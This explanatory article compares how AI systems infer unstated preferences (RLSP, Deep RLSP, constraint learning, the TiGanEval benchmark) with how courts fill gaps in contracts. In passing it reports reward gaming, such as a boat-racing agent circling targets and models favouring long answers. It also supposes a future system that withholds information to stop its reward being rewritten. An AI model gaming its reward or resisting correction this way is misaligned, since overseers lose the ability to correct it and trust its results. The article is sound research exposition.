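# Inferring unstated norms from existing arrangements: preference inference in AI and gap-filling in contract law

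## Why do instructions and contracts leave so much unsaid?

Preference inference and contractual gap-filling are both ways of working out what people expect but have not said. In preference inference, an artificial intelligence system estimates what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, their judgements or the way they have arranged their surroundings. In gap-filling, a court decides what a contract requires on a point the parties did not cover, drawing on the customs of the trade, the parties' earlier dealings and standard legal rules for filling gaps. In both settings, a gap is a question that the instruction or contract does not answer but that somebody still has to answer. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the two problems.

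### The box and the vase

The AI and contract law literatures use the same example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change that a machine causes while pursuing its task and that its instructions neither required nor ruled out.

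Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a hired person in the robot's place. Her contract pays a fixed sum for each box she carries across the room and has no clause about vases. There is no vase in the room when she signs, but when one turns up later, she walks around it. She expects that breaking it would have consequences for her whatever the contract contains. The owner may charge her for the vase or fire her, future employers may hear of it, and she may feel ashamed.

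The robot example uses a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores. A state is a description of the situation at one moment (where the robot is, where the boxes are, whether the vase is whole). An action is something the robot can do in that state, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A reward function assigns a number to states, or to combinations of state and action, and training searches for a policy that yields as much reward as possible over time. The specified reward is the function the designer wrote down, which may differ from what people want.

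An invented example shows how much that difference can matter. Suppose the specified reward is one point per box, and the robot moves 60 boxes an hour if it goes straight through the vase and 59 if it goes round. The owner would give up 30 boxes to keep the vase. The specified reward favours the straight path, 60 to 59, but the owner would prefer the detour, since losing the vase reduces the straight path's value to 30. The robot's calculation gives the vase a weight of zero, although the designer never chose that weight. Amodei and colleagues make the general point that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the rest, so training may favour major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

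The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues note that the robot might also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and it may not be feasible to list everything it should avoid damaging. A fixed list also wouldn't be right every time. In one variation by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and nobody cares about the vase. In a further variation, the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery.

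The problem also occurs beyond the toy example. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on computer tasks and found that leaving the constraints vague or unstated reduced task completion by only 2.1 percentage points but reduced compliance with the intended constraints by 73.0 points.

Contract law has names for what the hired carrier understands. An express term is one the parties stated in words, such as the price per box. An implied term is part of the contract although nobody stated it, such as a duty not to smash the owner's belongings. A default rule fills a gap unless the parties agree otherwise. If the law makes payment due when the work is finished, the parties can still write "within 30 days". An immutable rule applies whatever they agree. An employed carrier who signs for less than the legal minimum wage can still claim the difference. Hadfield-Menell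 and Hadfield argue that the carrier differs from the robot because her contract includes implied terms that she can work out from law and custom, and that aligned machines will need some comparable access to outside norms.

### Why nobody writes everything down

The economist's ideal is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. The equivalent for a machine would be a reward function that gave the right number for every state and action. But in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his Nobel lecture in economics, Hart (2017) describes actual contracts as poorly worded and ambiguous, with important things left out.

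In *Democratic Defaults* (2026), Stone distinguishes two ways that instructions and contracts can fall short. The parties may leave out what should happen in some contingency, or they may write an instruction so broad that it covers circumstances they would have wanted to treat differently. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, looks complete, but read literally it requires delivery even after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, and payment even if the peas are rotten. Only an omission leaves an actual blank in the agreement, but Stone points out that economists treat the two defects alike, because in both cases the agreement fails to identify what would be best for the parties jointly.

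A specified reward normally has the second defect. It returns a number for every state the robot can reach, including states the designer never imagined, so the robot never reaches a gap that would make it stop and ask.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pair the reasons for incomplete contracts with reasons for faulty rewards:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Counterpart in reward design |
|---|---|
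| The parties cannot think of every contingency | The designer cannot either, and side effects follow |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
| Nobody can describe some facts clearly, or prove them to a court | Known learning techniques cannot put some rewards into practice |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party to complete the contract in a dispute | The designer expects a third party to complete the reward |
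| The parties stay silent for strategic reasons | The designer hides information from the system, or the system acts to preserve its reward |

One reason is that people don't foresee every event. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) mentions the container ship that got wedged in the Suez Canal as a wild case and a storm as an everyday one. In Hart's example, the problem emerges more slowly. A power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term supply contract. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many potential impurities and the parties struggle to define purity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to produce but more expensive to burn, and the mine's owner may be within her rights to deliver it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a similar problem in reward design, where OpenAI rewarded a system for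 points in a boat-racing video game. The system scored well by circling around a group of targets and never finished the race. In both examples, the terms used, "coal" and "points", adequately described what people wanted in the cases they had in mind.

Parties may leave a contingency out of a contract even when they foresee it, because drafting a clause costs money. Suppose a clause would cost $500 to negotiate, and the event it covers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $100, so the clause is not worth writing. A designer weighs engineering hours in a similar way. For language models, *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) adds the high cost of collecting human annotations that capture people's values well.

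In *More Is Less* (2024), Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart doubt that this explanation covers everything. Many contracts have no penalty for breach, although breach is often not that unlikely or hard to describe. Few employers index wages to conditions in their industry, although doing so might avoid some layoffs. In 2020 few contracts had a clause on pandemics, and the two economists know of no evidence that parties have rushed to add one since.

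Contracts omit some terms because a party may be unable to observe the relevant fact, or because both parties may observe it but be unable to prove it to a court at reasonable cost. Stone gives a case in which performance is best for the parties in one state of the world and cancellation is best in a similar but unlikely state. If proving in court that the unlikely state had occurred would be very costly, the parties might sensibly agree to performance in both. They would then have chosen not to distinguish the two states, even though the omission looks careless.

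The equivalent in reward design is a quality that nobody knows how to score. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is much harder, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe. Language-model training has the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a method in which an automatic checker typically marks each answer 0 or 1. The method applies only where a checker can verify the output objectively, as in mathematics and coding, and even there the score usually captures a narrow notion of quality. For subjective tasks, developers still depend on human judgements, which also leave gaps. A model trained to be helpful may learn to write long answers because they score well, as Stanczak and colleagues point out.

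Adding more measurable terms may even make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from economics in which a teacher spends less time on creative problem-solving because their pay depends on test scores. A fixed salary that doesn't reward scores can be a better contract.

Parties who expect to know more later may deliberately leave a matter out of the contract and settle it then. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue that extra clauses can also harm the later bargaining. In their model, a buyer usually wants a basic good but sometimes needs an add-on, and a court can verify only some of those occasions. Where the contract does not fit, the parties renegotiate over the gain from changing it. Each feels entitled to a share of ½(1 + β), where β is at least 0 and below 1, so their claims add up to 1 + β times the gain. At β = 0.2, for example, each party expects 60 per cent. When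 β is above 0, at least one party will feel cheated, and aggrieved parties reduce the quality of their performance, which wastes value.

A clause covering the verifiable occasions prevents disputes on those occasions, but it gives the parties a second benchmark to dispute on all the others. In the model, the incomplete contract is strictly better if the parties already agree on a fair split (β = 0). This reasoning depends on a psychological assumption about grievance, and the model shows only a possible reason for leaving terms out, not how common that reason is.

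Designers likewise release systems with a provisional reward and revise it as they learn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a choice between releasing now, at the risk of harm in the meantime, and waiting for better information. They say less about having a third party fill the gaps. A contract can leave a point to a judge who will know what actually happened, but they name no equivalent for robots and leave open whether robots will need their own legal institutions.

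Of the reasons contracts leave terms unstated, the strategic ones apply least well to AI. A buyer who proposes a low penalty for breach may lead the seller to suspect that breach is likely, so the buyer keeps quiet. Some contract scholars would respond to such silence with a default rule the silent party dislikes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that designers do not bargain strategically with machines, but they offer two parallels. One is adversarial blinding, which Amodei and colleagues had proposed to stop a system from learning how its reward is generated, so that the system cannot easily game the reward. The other is a possible future system that predicts a rewrite of its reward and withholds information to prevent it. Although both involve hidden information, they do not much resemble a negotiator leaving a wish unstated to get a better price.

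### What remains when the words run out

The reason for a silence affects what anyone can later infer from it. If the parties knew they disagreed and signed anyway, Arbel and Hoffman argue, they had no shared wish that an interpreter could recover. If they had an understanding but thought it not worth writing down, the rest of the document may still indicate what it was. Even if nobody thought of the problem, the document shows what kind of parties they were and what kind of deal they were making. Outsiders often cannot tell which of these happened, because a contract that doesn't mention storms looks much the same whether the parties never thought of them or decided they weren't worth addressing.

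Machine-learning researchers have looked for evidence outside the instruction. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. If people in an office always carry boxes round the vase, and the detour adds ten seconds to each trip, they presumably value keeping the vase intact more than saving that time. That conclusion relies heavily on an assumption about why they take the detour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) stresses that a designer must build in assumptions about how preferences relate to what the system observes. Its experiments gave little support to the simplest assumption, that people infer what someone values most from what that person chooses most often.

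*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes how a robot can infer what people want without watching them. People have arranged the room to suit themselves before the robot starts, so acting is more likely to spoil the room than doing nothing is. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room is evidence that people have been taking care around it. A court reasons similarly when it looks to trade customs or the parties' past dealings to fill a gap in a contract.

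AI researchers and contract lawyers therefore both need to work out what a machine or a court may infer from an existing arrangement. The intact vase suggests that somebody cares about it. But the boxes were also part of the existing arrangement, and the owner wanted them moved.

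## How can a machine infer what people want from the state of their surroundings?

People reason about unfamiliar objects the same way they reason about the unbroken vase. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of someone who comes across an elaborate house of cards. She has probably never seen one like it, but she takes care not to knock it down because someone must have built it, and nobody would have put in that much work without caring about the result.

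*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* turns this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It takes a single observation of the environment, made when the robot starts work, and estimates the reward function of the person who had acted there before, whom the paper calls Alice.

### Five trips past a vase

In an invented example, Alice has crossed the room five times, each time choosing between two equally long paths, one of which runs over the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she has a 1/2 chance of missing it on each trip, so the chance that it is still intact is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 per cent. If she cares a lot, the chance is close to 1. A robot that starts with even odds that she cares and then sees the vase intact should end with odds of about 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97 per cent.

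The result depends on how many chances Alice had to break the vase. One trip would raise the probability that she cares about it only to 67 per cent, and ten trips would raise it to 99.9 per cent. If her route never passed the vase, the vase would be intact whether she cared or not. Both likelihoods would be 1, and the robot's estimate would stay at 50 per cent however many trips she made.

### From the vase to a reward function

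RLSP generalises this calculation to many possible preferences and to pasts that the robot never saw. It describes each state by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on a carpet. A designer writes this list by hand. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

r(s) = θ · f(s)

Here θ is the list of weights that the algorithm must find. A weight of −2 on broken vases means that each broken vase subtracts two points at every time step.

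To do so it needs a model of how a person with given weights would behave. RLSP assumes that Alice is noisily rational (the technical term is Boltzmann-rational), so that she usually takes the better action but sometimes doesn't:

π(a | s, θ) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′), summing over all actions a′ open to her

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. It is the reward of the current state plus the value of what may follow, assuming Alice keeps choosing in the same noisy way. She picks almost at random between actions of nearly equal value, but nearly always takes an action that is much better than the alternatives.

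In the vase example, suppose Alice loses w points in total if she walks over the vase. She then takes the clear path with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is one half at w = 0 and about 98 per cent at w = 4. At w = 4, the vase therefore survives five trips with probability 0.91. If the two values of w start out equally likely, finding the vase intact raises the probability of w = 4 to about 97 per cent, the same result as with the rough figure of "close to 1".

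The next step is to score each candidate θ by how likely it makes the observed state, s₀. A past τ is a full sequence of states and actions that ends in s₀. Its probability is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability that Alice would choose that action and that the action would have that effect. The robot doesn't know which past happened, so RLSP adds up all of them:

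p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summing over every past τ of length T that ends in s₀

With w = 0, the five trips could have gone in 32 equally likely ways. Alice breaks the vase in 31 of them, so they don't end in the observed room and add nothing to the sum. The remaining one contributes the 1/32.

This step requires the robot to know the dynamics of the environment, meaning what each action does and what changes by itself. Otherwise the robot would struggle to tell whether people produced a feature of the room or it would have been there anyway.

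RLSP then improves the weights by gradient ascent, which means changing them repeatedly in the direction that makes the observed state more likely:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

For each possible past, the algorithm calculates how the weights would have to change to make that past more likely. It then averages these changes, counting a past more heavily if it is more probable given the observed state and the current weights. In an environment without chance events, the change for a single past is the total of each feature along that past minus the total the model predicts for someone with the current weights who starts from the same place.

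In the vase example, the model predicts at w = 0 that Alice walks over the vase on 2.5 of her five trips. The vase is intact, so she must have walked over it on none of them. Subtracting zero from 2.5 gives a gradient of 2.5, which raises w. The predicted number, 5/(1 + eʷ), falls as w rises but never reaches zero, so w would grow indefinitely if the vase were the only consideration. The researchers prevented this with a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped starting assumption that large weights are unlikely. With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1, w settles at about 1.2.

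The number of possible pasts grows very fast with the number of steps. Five possible actions at each of 20 steps give about 95 trillion action sequences. In a small gridworld (a simulated world of squares), many of these sequences pass through the same states, so RLSP can use dynamic programming to avoid repeating calculations. The researchers also derived a version that samples from the whole range of plausible weights instead of returning a single best estimate. A robot could use that version to identify which preferences it is unsure about, but it was slower and noisier in initial runs, and the researchers did not test it further.

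### Combining the inferred reward with the instruction

A robot that followed only the inferred reward would often do nothing. RLSP assumes that Alice was pursuing her preferences when she left the room as it is, so the present state usually gets a very high score, and the robot is already in it. The specified reward has to supply a reason to act. RLSP adds the two together:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

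θ_Alice holds the inferred weights, θ_spec holds the weights the designer wrote down, and λ sets how much the designer's weights count.

The box-carrying robot can move 60 boxes an hour by going through the vase and 59 by going round it. If the inferred penalty for breaking the vase is 1.2 points, the straight path gains λ points over an hour for the extra box and loses 1.2 for the vase. The robot goes round the vase when λ is below 1.2 and through it when λ is above 1.2.

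The method doesn't specify a value for λ, and the researchers tuned it for every algorithm they compared. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, say there is no clear way to set it, because it depends on the scales of the two rewards. When they reran the gridworld tests, they put the multiplier on the inferred reward and raised it from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they had deliberately chosen specified rewards that produced bad behaviour, so they knew the behaviour should change. A designer who doesn't know whether the instruction is faulty can't choose the multiplier this way.

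*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* also tried centring the prior on the specified reward, so that the inference starts from the instruction and adjusts it. This treats the instruction as a good guess about what Alice was doing before, but she is probably giving it because she wants something changed. The instruction should therefore differ from her past behaviour in predictable ways, so this method may be less principled than it looks. In the tests it performed about as well as simple addition, with some evidence that addition was more robust.

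Neither method removes the conflict between an instruction to change something and an inferred reward that mostly favours leaving things alone. The paper suggests separating the task Alice was doing ("go to the black door") from the conditions she respected while doing it ("don't break vases"), and keeping only the conditions. If several people had used the room for different purposes, they would have had these conditions in common. The paper also suggests having the robot tell Alice about conflicts and ask her what she wants.

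### Five gridworld tests

The researchers compared RLSP with three alternatives. The simplest robot follows only the specified reward. A second adds a deviation penalty, which increases as the features move further from their starting values. A third adds a relative reachability penalty for making states harder to reach than they would be if the robot had done nothing.

In the main tests, RLSP was given Alice's starting point. The table has six rows because the batteries world has an easy and a hard version.

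| Test | Specified reward only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
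| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first room, the robot must reach a purple door, and a vase stands in the way. RLSP gives broken vases a negative weight, so the robot walks round the vase. It also gives carpets a small positive weight, because most of Alice's likely routes crossed them. Alice did not actually like carpets, so the inferred preference is spurious, though harmless here.

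The toy train moves around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The deviation penalty fails because the train's location is one of the features, and a moving train keeps leaving its starting position. The robot therefore breaks the train immediately to stop it moving. RLSP puts no weight on any particular train location, because such a weight would not help explain the observed state.

In the apples world, the specified reward is zero everywhere. The robot sees two apples in a basket that was empty when Alice started. RLSP gives apples in the basket a positive weight, so the robot picks more. The two penalties can only discourage change, so they give the robot no reason to pick apples. It is less clear whether the robot should pick them, and the paper warns that a robot may carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

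The batteries world tests how the methods handle a side effect that Alice wants. The train stops unless it gets a new battery within ten time steps, and one of the two batteries is already gone. In the easy version, the specified reward includes keeping the train running, while in the hard version it covers only the purple door. Both penalties count using up a battery as damage. RLSP infers from the missing battery that Alice wants the train to keep running, so the robot delivers the other one. RLSP also infers that she dislikes having batteries around, since the observed state fits that preference almost equally well.

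RLSP fails when the vase is far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her destination but lies on the robot's own route. Hardly any plausible past involves Alice breaking it, so the weight on broken vases stays near zero and the robot walks through it. This is the case in the worked example where the probability stays at 50 per cent. Both penalties protect this vase because they take no account of what Alice did. Lindner and colleagues, who later used the same test, say that an algorithm should learn nothing significant about vases here. That seems to be the right inference, but the vase still breaks, so a designer worried about such cases would need another safeguard.

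The researchers built these worlds to bring out particular properties of the method, and the hand-written features already included some such as "number of broken vases". The tests therefore show that this kind of inference can separate wanted from unwanted side effects, but not how often it would do so in a real house.

### What if the robot doesn't know when or where Alice started?

A robot normally won't know where Alice was when she began. The researchers repeated the tests assuming that every starting state was equally likely. In the room with the vase, the negative weight on broken vases shrank, because in many of the added pasts Alice had no opportunity to break one. The same happens in the worked example. If there is only an even chance that her route passed the vase, the likelihood of an intact vase under indifference rises from 1/32 to about 0.52, and the probability that she cares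 falls from 97 to 66 per cent.

The robot still behaved well in the first four worlds, and its spurious liking for carpets disappeared. It also stopped breaking the far-away vase, because some of the possible pasts now began at the purple door, and Alice's shortest route from there would have gone over the vase. Uncertainty improved the result, but by making the robot count opportunities that Alice never had. This error was a safe one here, since at worst it would make the robot protect a vase that nobody cared about.

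The algorithm also needs a value for T, the number of time steps Alice has been acting. If T is too small, the algorithm performs worse, because one or two actions could have served many different goals. If T is too large, RLSP still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived ten trips is better evidence than one that has survived five.

Learning what to do is more sensitive to an error in T, the number of time steps Alice is assumed to have acted for. Two apples collected in 100 time steps suggest that Alice hardly cared about apples, since she could have picked many more. In the batteries world, a robot that assumes 100 time steps must conclude that Alice waited until the 98th to put the battery in, which fits no reward function very well. In these small worlds, a robot with a wrong T at worst did about as well as one with the specified reward alone. The researchers were unsure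 whether this would hold in the real world, where people make long plans and a robot may see the results of only part of a plan.

### Deep RLSP

RLSP can sum over every possible past only if a computer can list every state. Deep RLSP, a version by Lindner and colleagues, removes that restriction by sampling pasts backwards from the observed state. One neural network, the inverse policy, predicts the action that Alice probably took last. Another, the inverse dynamics model, predicts the state she was in when she took it. Repeating these two steps yields a possible past.

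The algorithm then starts from the beginning of that simulated past and runs forwards, choosing actions as a person with the current weights would. The gradient becomes:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) ≈ (average feature totals of the backward runs) − (average feature totals of the forward runs)

Suppose the observed vase is intact but the current weights reward breaking it. The backward runs must end with an intact vase, while the forward runs end with a broken one. The subtraction therefore lowers the reward for broken vases and raises it for intact ones. The weights stop changing when the two sets of runs have the same feature totals.

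Deep RLSP also learns its own features. A neural network, the variational autoencoder, learns to represent each state by 30 numbers from which it can roughly reconstruct the original, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Lindner and colleagues learned the features separately from the reward because a single state contains too little information to train both. A more flexible reward could give one point to the observed state and none to any other.

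They tested the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on three bodies: a pole that has to stay balanced, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, and a one-legged hopper. They first trained a policy on the true reward, then took states from its runs and gave only those states to Deep RLSP. One comparison method, AverageFeatures, skips the simulated past and rewards states for resembling the observed one. The other, GAIL, is an established imitation method that also needs actions, so they gave it one action and the resulting state as well. The table gives average scores over three runs when the methods had one example to learn from.

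| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Half-cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, run ends at a fall | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

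With ten states, Deep RLSP scored 6,917 running forwards, 7,917 running backwards and 2,998 on the second hopper test. The first hopper test understates what Deep RLSP learned, because its hopper jumped but often fell, while GAIL's lasted longer by standing still or toppling slowly. The score of 303 for the pole has a standard error of 299, which would be consistent with one good run and two failures.

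AverageFeatures did better than the full method on both running tasks and both hopper tests. A snapshot of a running half-cheetah includes the speed of its joints, so it already contains most of what there is to learn, and copying it works well. AverageFeatures failed on the pole and in several gridworlds. In the batteries world, it inferred that nobody should use up the remaining battery, because the observed state had one left. Simulating the past is worthwhile when the observed state resulted from effort that is no longer visible in it.

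Lindner and colleagues also tried two skills that have no obvious reward function. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the half-cheetah on its front leg fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. Jumping was harder to learn. From one state, the half-cheetah hopped erratically, and Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match the original jump reasonably closely. A single mid-air state probably doesn't determine the rest of the jump.

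Several findings are discouraging for anyone who wants to use the method in a home. The method simulated only ten time steps into the past, and simulating up to 30 gave worse results because errors in the inverse dynamics model accumulated. It still needed a simulator for the forward runs, since rewards learned with a learned forward model did not carry over to the actual environment. For the two skills, training harder on the learned reward gave worse behaviour than the policy the learning process itself produced, so the inferred reward was only a rough guide. The MuJoCo states also came from a policy in the middle of its task, and learning from them is a different problem from inferring preferences from a room that somebody has arranged and left. Only the gridworlds tested for side effects.

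### The state as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, place this kind of inference in a wider framework. They treat many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes more or less in line with the reward she wants:

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c))), summing over all options c in C

C is the set of options a person has, and c* is the one she chose. The grounding function ψ translates each option into behaviour that the reward function can score, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. For instance, someone who switches a robot off could have left it alone. ψ translates switching it off into the robot stopping where it is, and leaving it alone into the robot carrying on. The robot can conclude that she preferred it to stop.

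For the state of a room, the options are all the states the room could have been in. The grounding function links each state to every past that could have led to it and treats those pasts as equally likely, so the reward of a state is the average reward of its pasts. RLSP instead adds up the probabilities of the pasts, which can give a very different result.

Suppose a room could be in one of two states, each with four possible pasts. For state A, one past is worth 4 points and the other three are worth nothing. For state B, each past is worth 1 point. The average is 1 point for both states, so with β = 1 Jeon and colleagues' formula gives each a probability of 50 per cent. RLSP's model of Alice makes the probability of each past proportional to the exponential of its reward, which gives state A a probability of (e⁴ + 3)/(e⁴ + 3 + 4e), or about 84 per cent. RLSP's model seems closer to how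 people act, since someone who wanted state A would have reached it through the past worth 4 points.

The framework is more useful for combining evidence. If the observations are independent given the reward, the robot can multiply the likelihoods from sources such as the state of the room, a correction and a demonstration. The specified reward can be one of the observations. Jeon and colleagues treat it as the designer's choice among the rewards she might have written, made because it led to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. In principle this could replace the sum that uses λ, although somebody would still have to set a β for each source. Their case study combined a specified reward with a physical improvement and comparisons, but did not include the state of the environment.

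Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot may be wrong about which options the person had, because nobody listed them. For example, the robot can learn something from the intact, far-away vase only if Alice could realistically have broken it.

### Later work

Newer research relaxes some of RLSP's assumptions, often by using more evidence than one state. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the single snapshot but replaced the fixed T with pasts of any length. Their method also allows that the person may not have reached her goal yet. It assumes that the snapshot is equally likely to have come from any moment along her path, so a path of n steps through the observed state gets a weight of 1/n.

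An earlier method for such snapshots simulated complete paths and discarded those that missed the observed state, which took more than 300,000 simulated paths per goal in a grid of 49 squares. Chandra and colleagues' method starts at the observed state and traces paths backwards, much as graphics software traces light back from the camera, and needed about ten. In one test, somebody spelling a word with blocks has to leave before finishing, and the method infers the word from the blocks on the table. Its answers correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people, though those judgements may be wrong. The method also assumes the person has a single goal, which it picks from a list, so it doesn't learn a separate preference about what to avoid on the way.

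Other researchers infer constraints, which are limits that a person respects while pursuing a known goal. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a standard procedure that alternates between two steps. The first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current estimate of the constraint. The second trains a classifier to distinguish the states this policy visits from those an expert visits. If the policy keeps crossing a patch of floor that the expert always avoids, the classifier learns to mark that patch as forbidden.

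*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method for inferring an unknown constraint using only demonstrations in which the expert respected it. The method uses these demonstrations to learn how the system moves, then generates variations near each one that would have earned more reward. The expert passed these up, so the method treats them as probably forbidden. It also uses the mathematical conditions for a constrained optimum, under which any small change that would improve the reward must violate a constraint. In simulated control tasks, the method recovered constraints better and led to safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from fixed datasets.

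The vase example uses the same reasoning, since Alice's five detours are informative because an indifferent person would not have made them all. But Zhang and colleagues' method requires complete trajectories and, in the main setting, a known reward. With a hard constraint, nobody has to choose λ, but a robot that treats "don't break the vase" as absolute will go round the vase even when the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

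Researchers have also addressed RLSP's requirement that the robot know the dynamics. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and a reward together while the robot acts. Its examples are pairs of observations with no record of the actions between them. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) further drops the assumption that the machine knows which part of its surroundings is the agent. Its system must identify the agent from a stream of observations before it can infer what the agent is doing. Both methods need observations over time, which a robot entering an unfamiliar room doesn't have.

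In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) instead looked inside a trained agent. The agent collected apples near a simulated human who became angry and took apples back if it collected too many, so it had to track the human's mood. A classifier trained on the agent's internal activations, with 50 labelled examples, predicted whether the human was content with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on the raw image of the environment scored 0.80. When the human's anger carried no penalty for the agent, the score from its activations fell to 0.79. So the agent's network carried extra information about the human only when tracking the human's mood helped the agent.

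*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) comes closest to a test of tidying in real homes. Ramachandruni and Chernova had 72 people arrange household objects in simulated pantries, fridges, cabinets and shelves, then removed some objects and had models predict where each person had put them. Their system, which gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 both the partly filled shelves and the same person's earlier arrangements, placed 59 per cent of objects correctly. A model that used only the current scene placed 37 per cent correctly, and 31 per cent in kinds of furniture that were not in its training data.

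Part of that gap probably comes from the language model's general knowledge of where things go, since the weaker system was a smaller, specialised one. On well-filled shelves, the current scene was about as useful as a single earlier arrangement. The people were less consistent than the rule-based users in older datasets and often put the same object in different places at different times, so some placements scored as errors were ones the person would have accepted. The system could also mistake an accident, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, for a preference.

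## How well do today's AI agents pick up requirements nobody stated?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and receives the result before choosing the next. RLSP has to simulate the past, but an agent working on a computer can often read a record of it. For example, a server log lists the payments that went through, and a project's documentation may explain why the code works as it does.

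The agent also starts with far more knowledge than RLSP, which works from a hand-written list of features. A language model has learned from its training text that, for instance, customers object to paying twice. But RLSP receives the whole state at once, while an agent has to decide which files to open and may miss the one that matters. The agent also doesn't normally produce a likelihood calculation that someone could check afterwards.

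*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from online shopping. Checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so a simple retry would complete the missing payments but charge many customers twice. The agent should check whether each payment went through before retrying it.

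To work this out, the agent has to combine general knowledge that duplicate charges are bad with evidence from the log that these timed-out payments usually succeeded. It also has to notice that the user's proposed fix depends on an incomplete understanding of the problem.

### A benchmark with discoverable requirements

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, TiGanEval, to measure how well agents infer unstated requirements. It contains 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks, which include machine-learning experiments and studies of devices. Each task has five true requirements, which the finished work must meet whether or not the user knows about them. The user's first instruction covers none of the five in 39 per cent of tasks, one in 50 per cent and two in 11 per cent.

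The agent can discover all the other requirements before it submits anything, by reading the project's files or records of earlier runs, or by running experiments. A group of AI agents created the tasks by taking fully specified tasks and removing the stated requirements while keeping the evidence for them. Human experts then reviewed every task and fixed those that had too little evidence or a file that revealed the answer.

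In one task, a user called Marek wants a nightly check for unexpected changes to a company's computer settings. He wants a list of problems for the morning operator and a compliance figure for a Monday meeting, and he says that settings arriving in a different order should not count as a change. He doesn't mention that a problem lasting several nights should keep a single entry, or that a problem should get a new entry if it clears and later returns. The agent can learn both rules from the recorded runs.

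The researchers compared three conditions:

- In the full condition, the user states all five requirements.
- In the partial condition, the user gives the incomplete instruction. The agent's system prompt describes the user's messages as evidence and warns that the user may be wrong about causes.
- In the literal condition, the user gives the same incomplete instruction, but the system prompt forbids the agent to infer anything beyond it.

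The full and partial conditions use the same system prompt. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the eight strongest of the twelve models met all five requirements. The results are for the first submission unless the column heading gives a different number.

| Model | Literal | Partial | Partial, after four submissions | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
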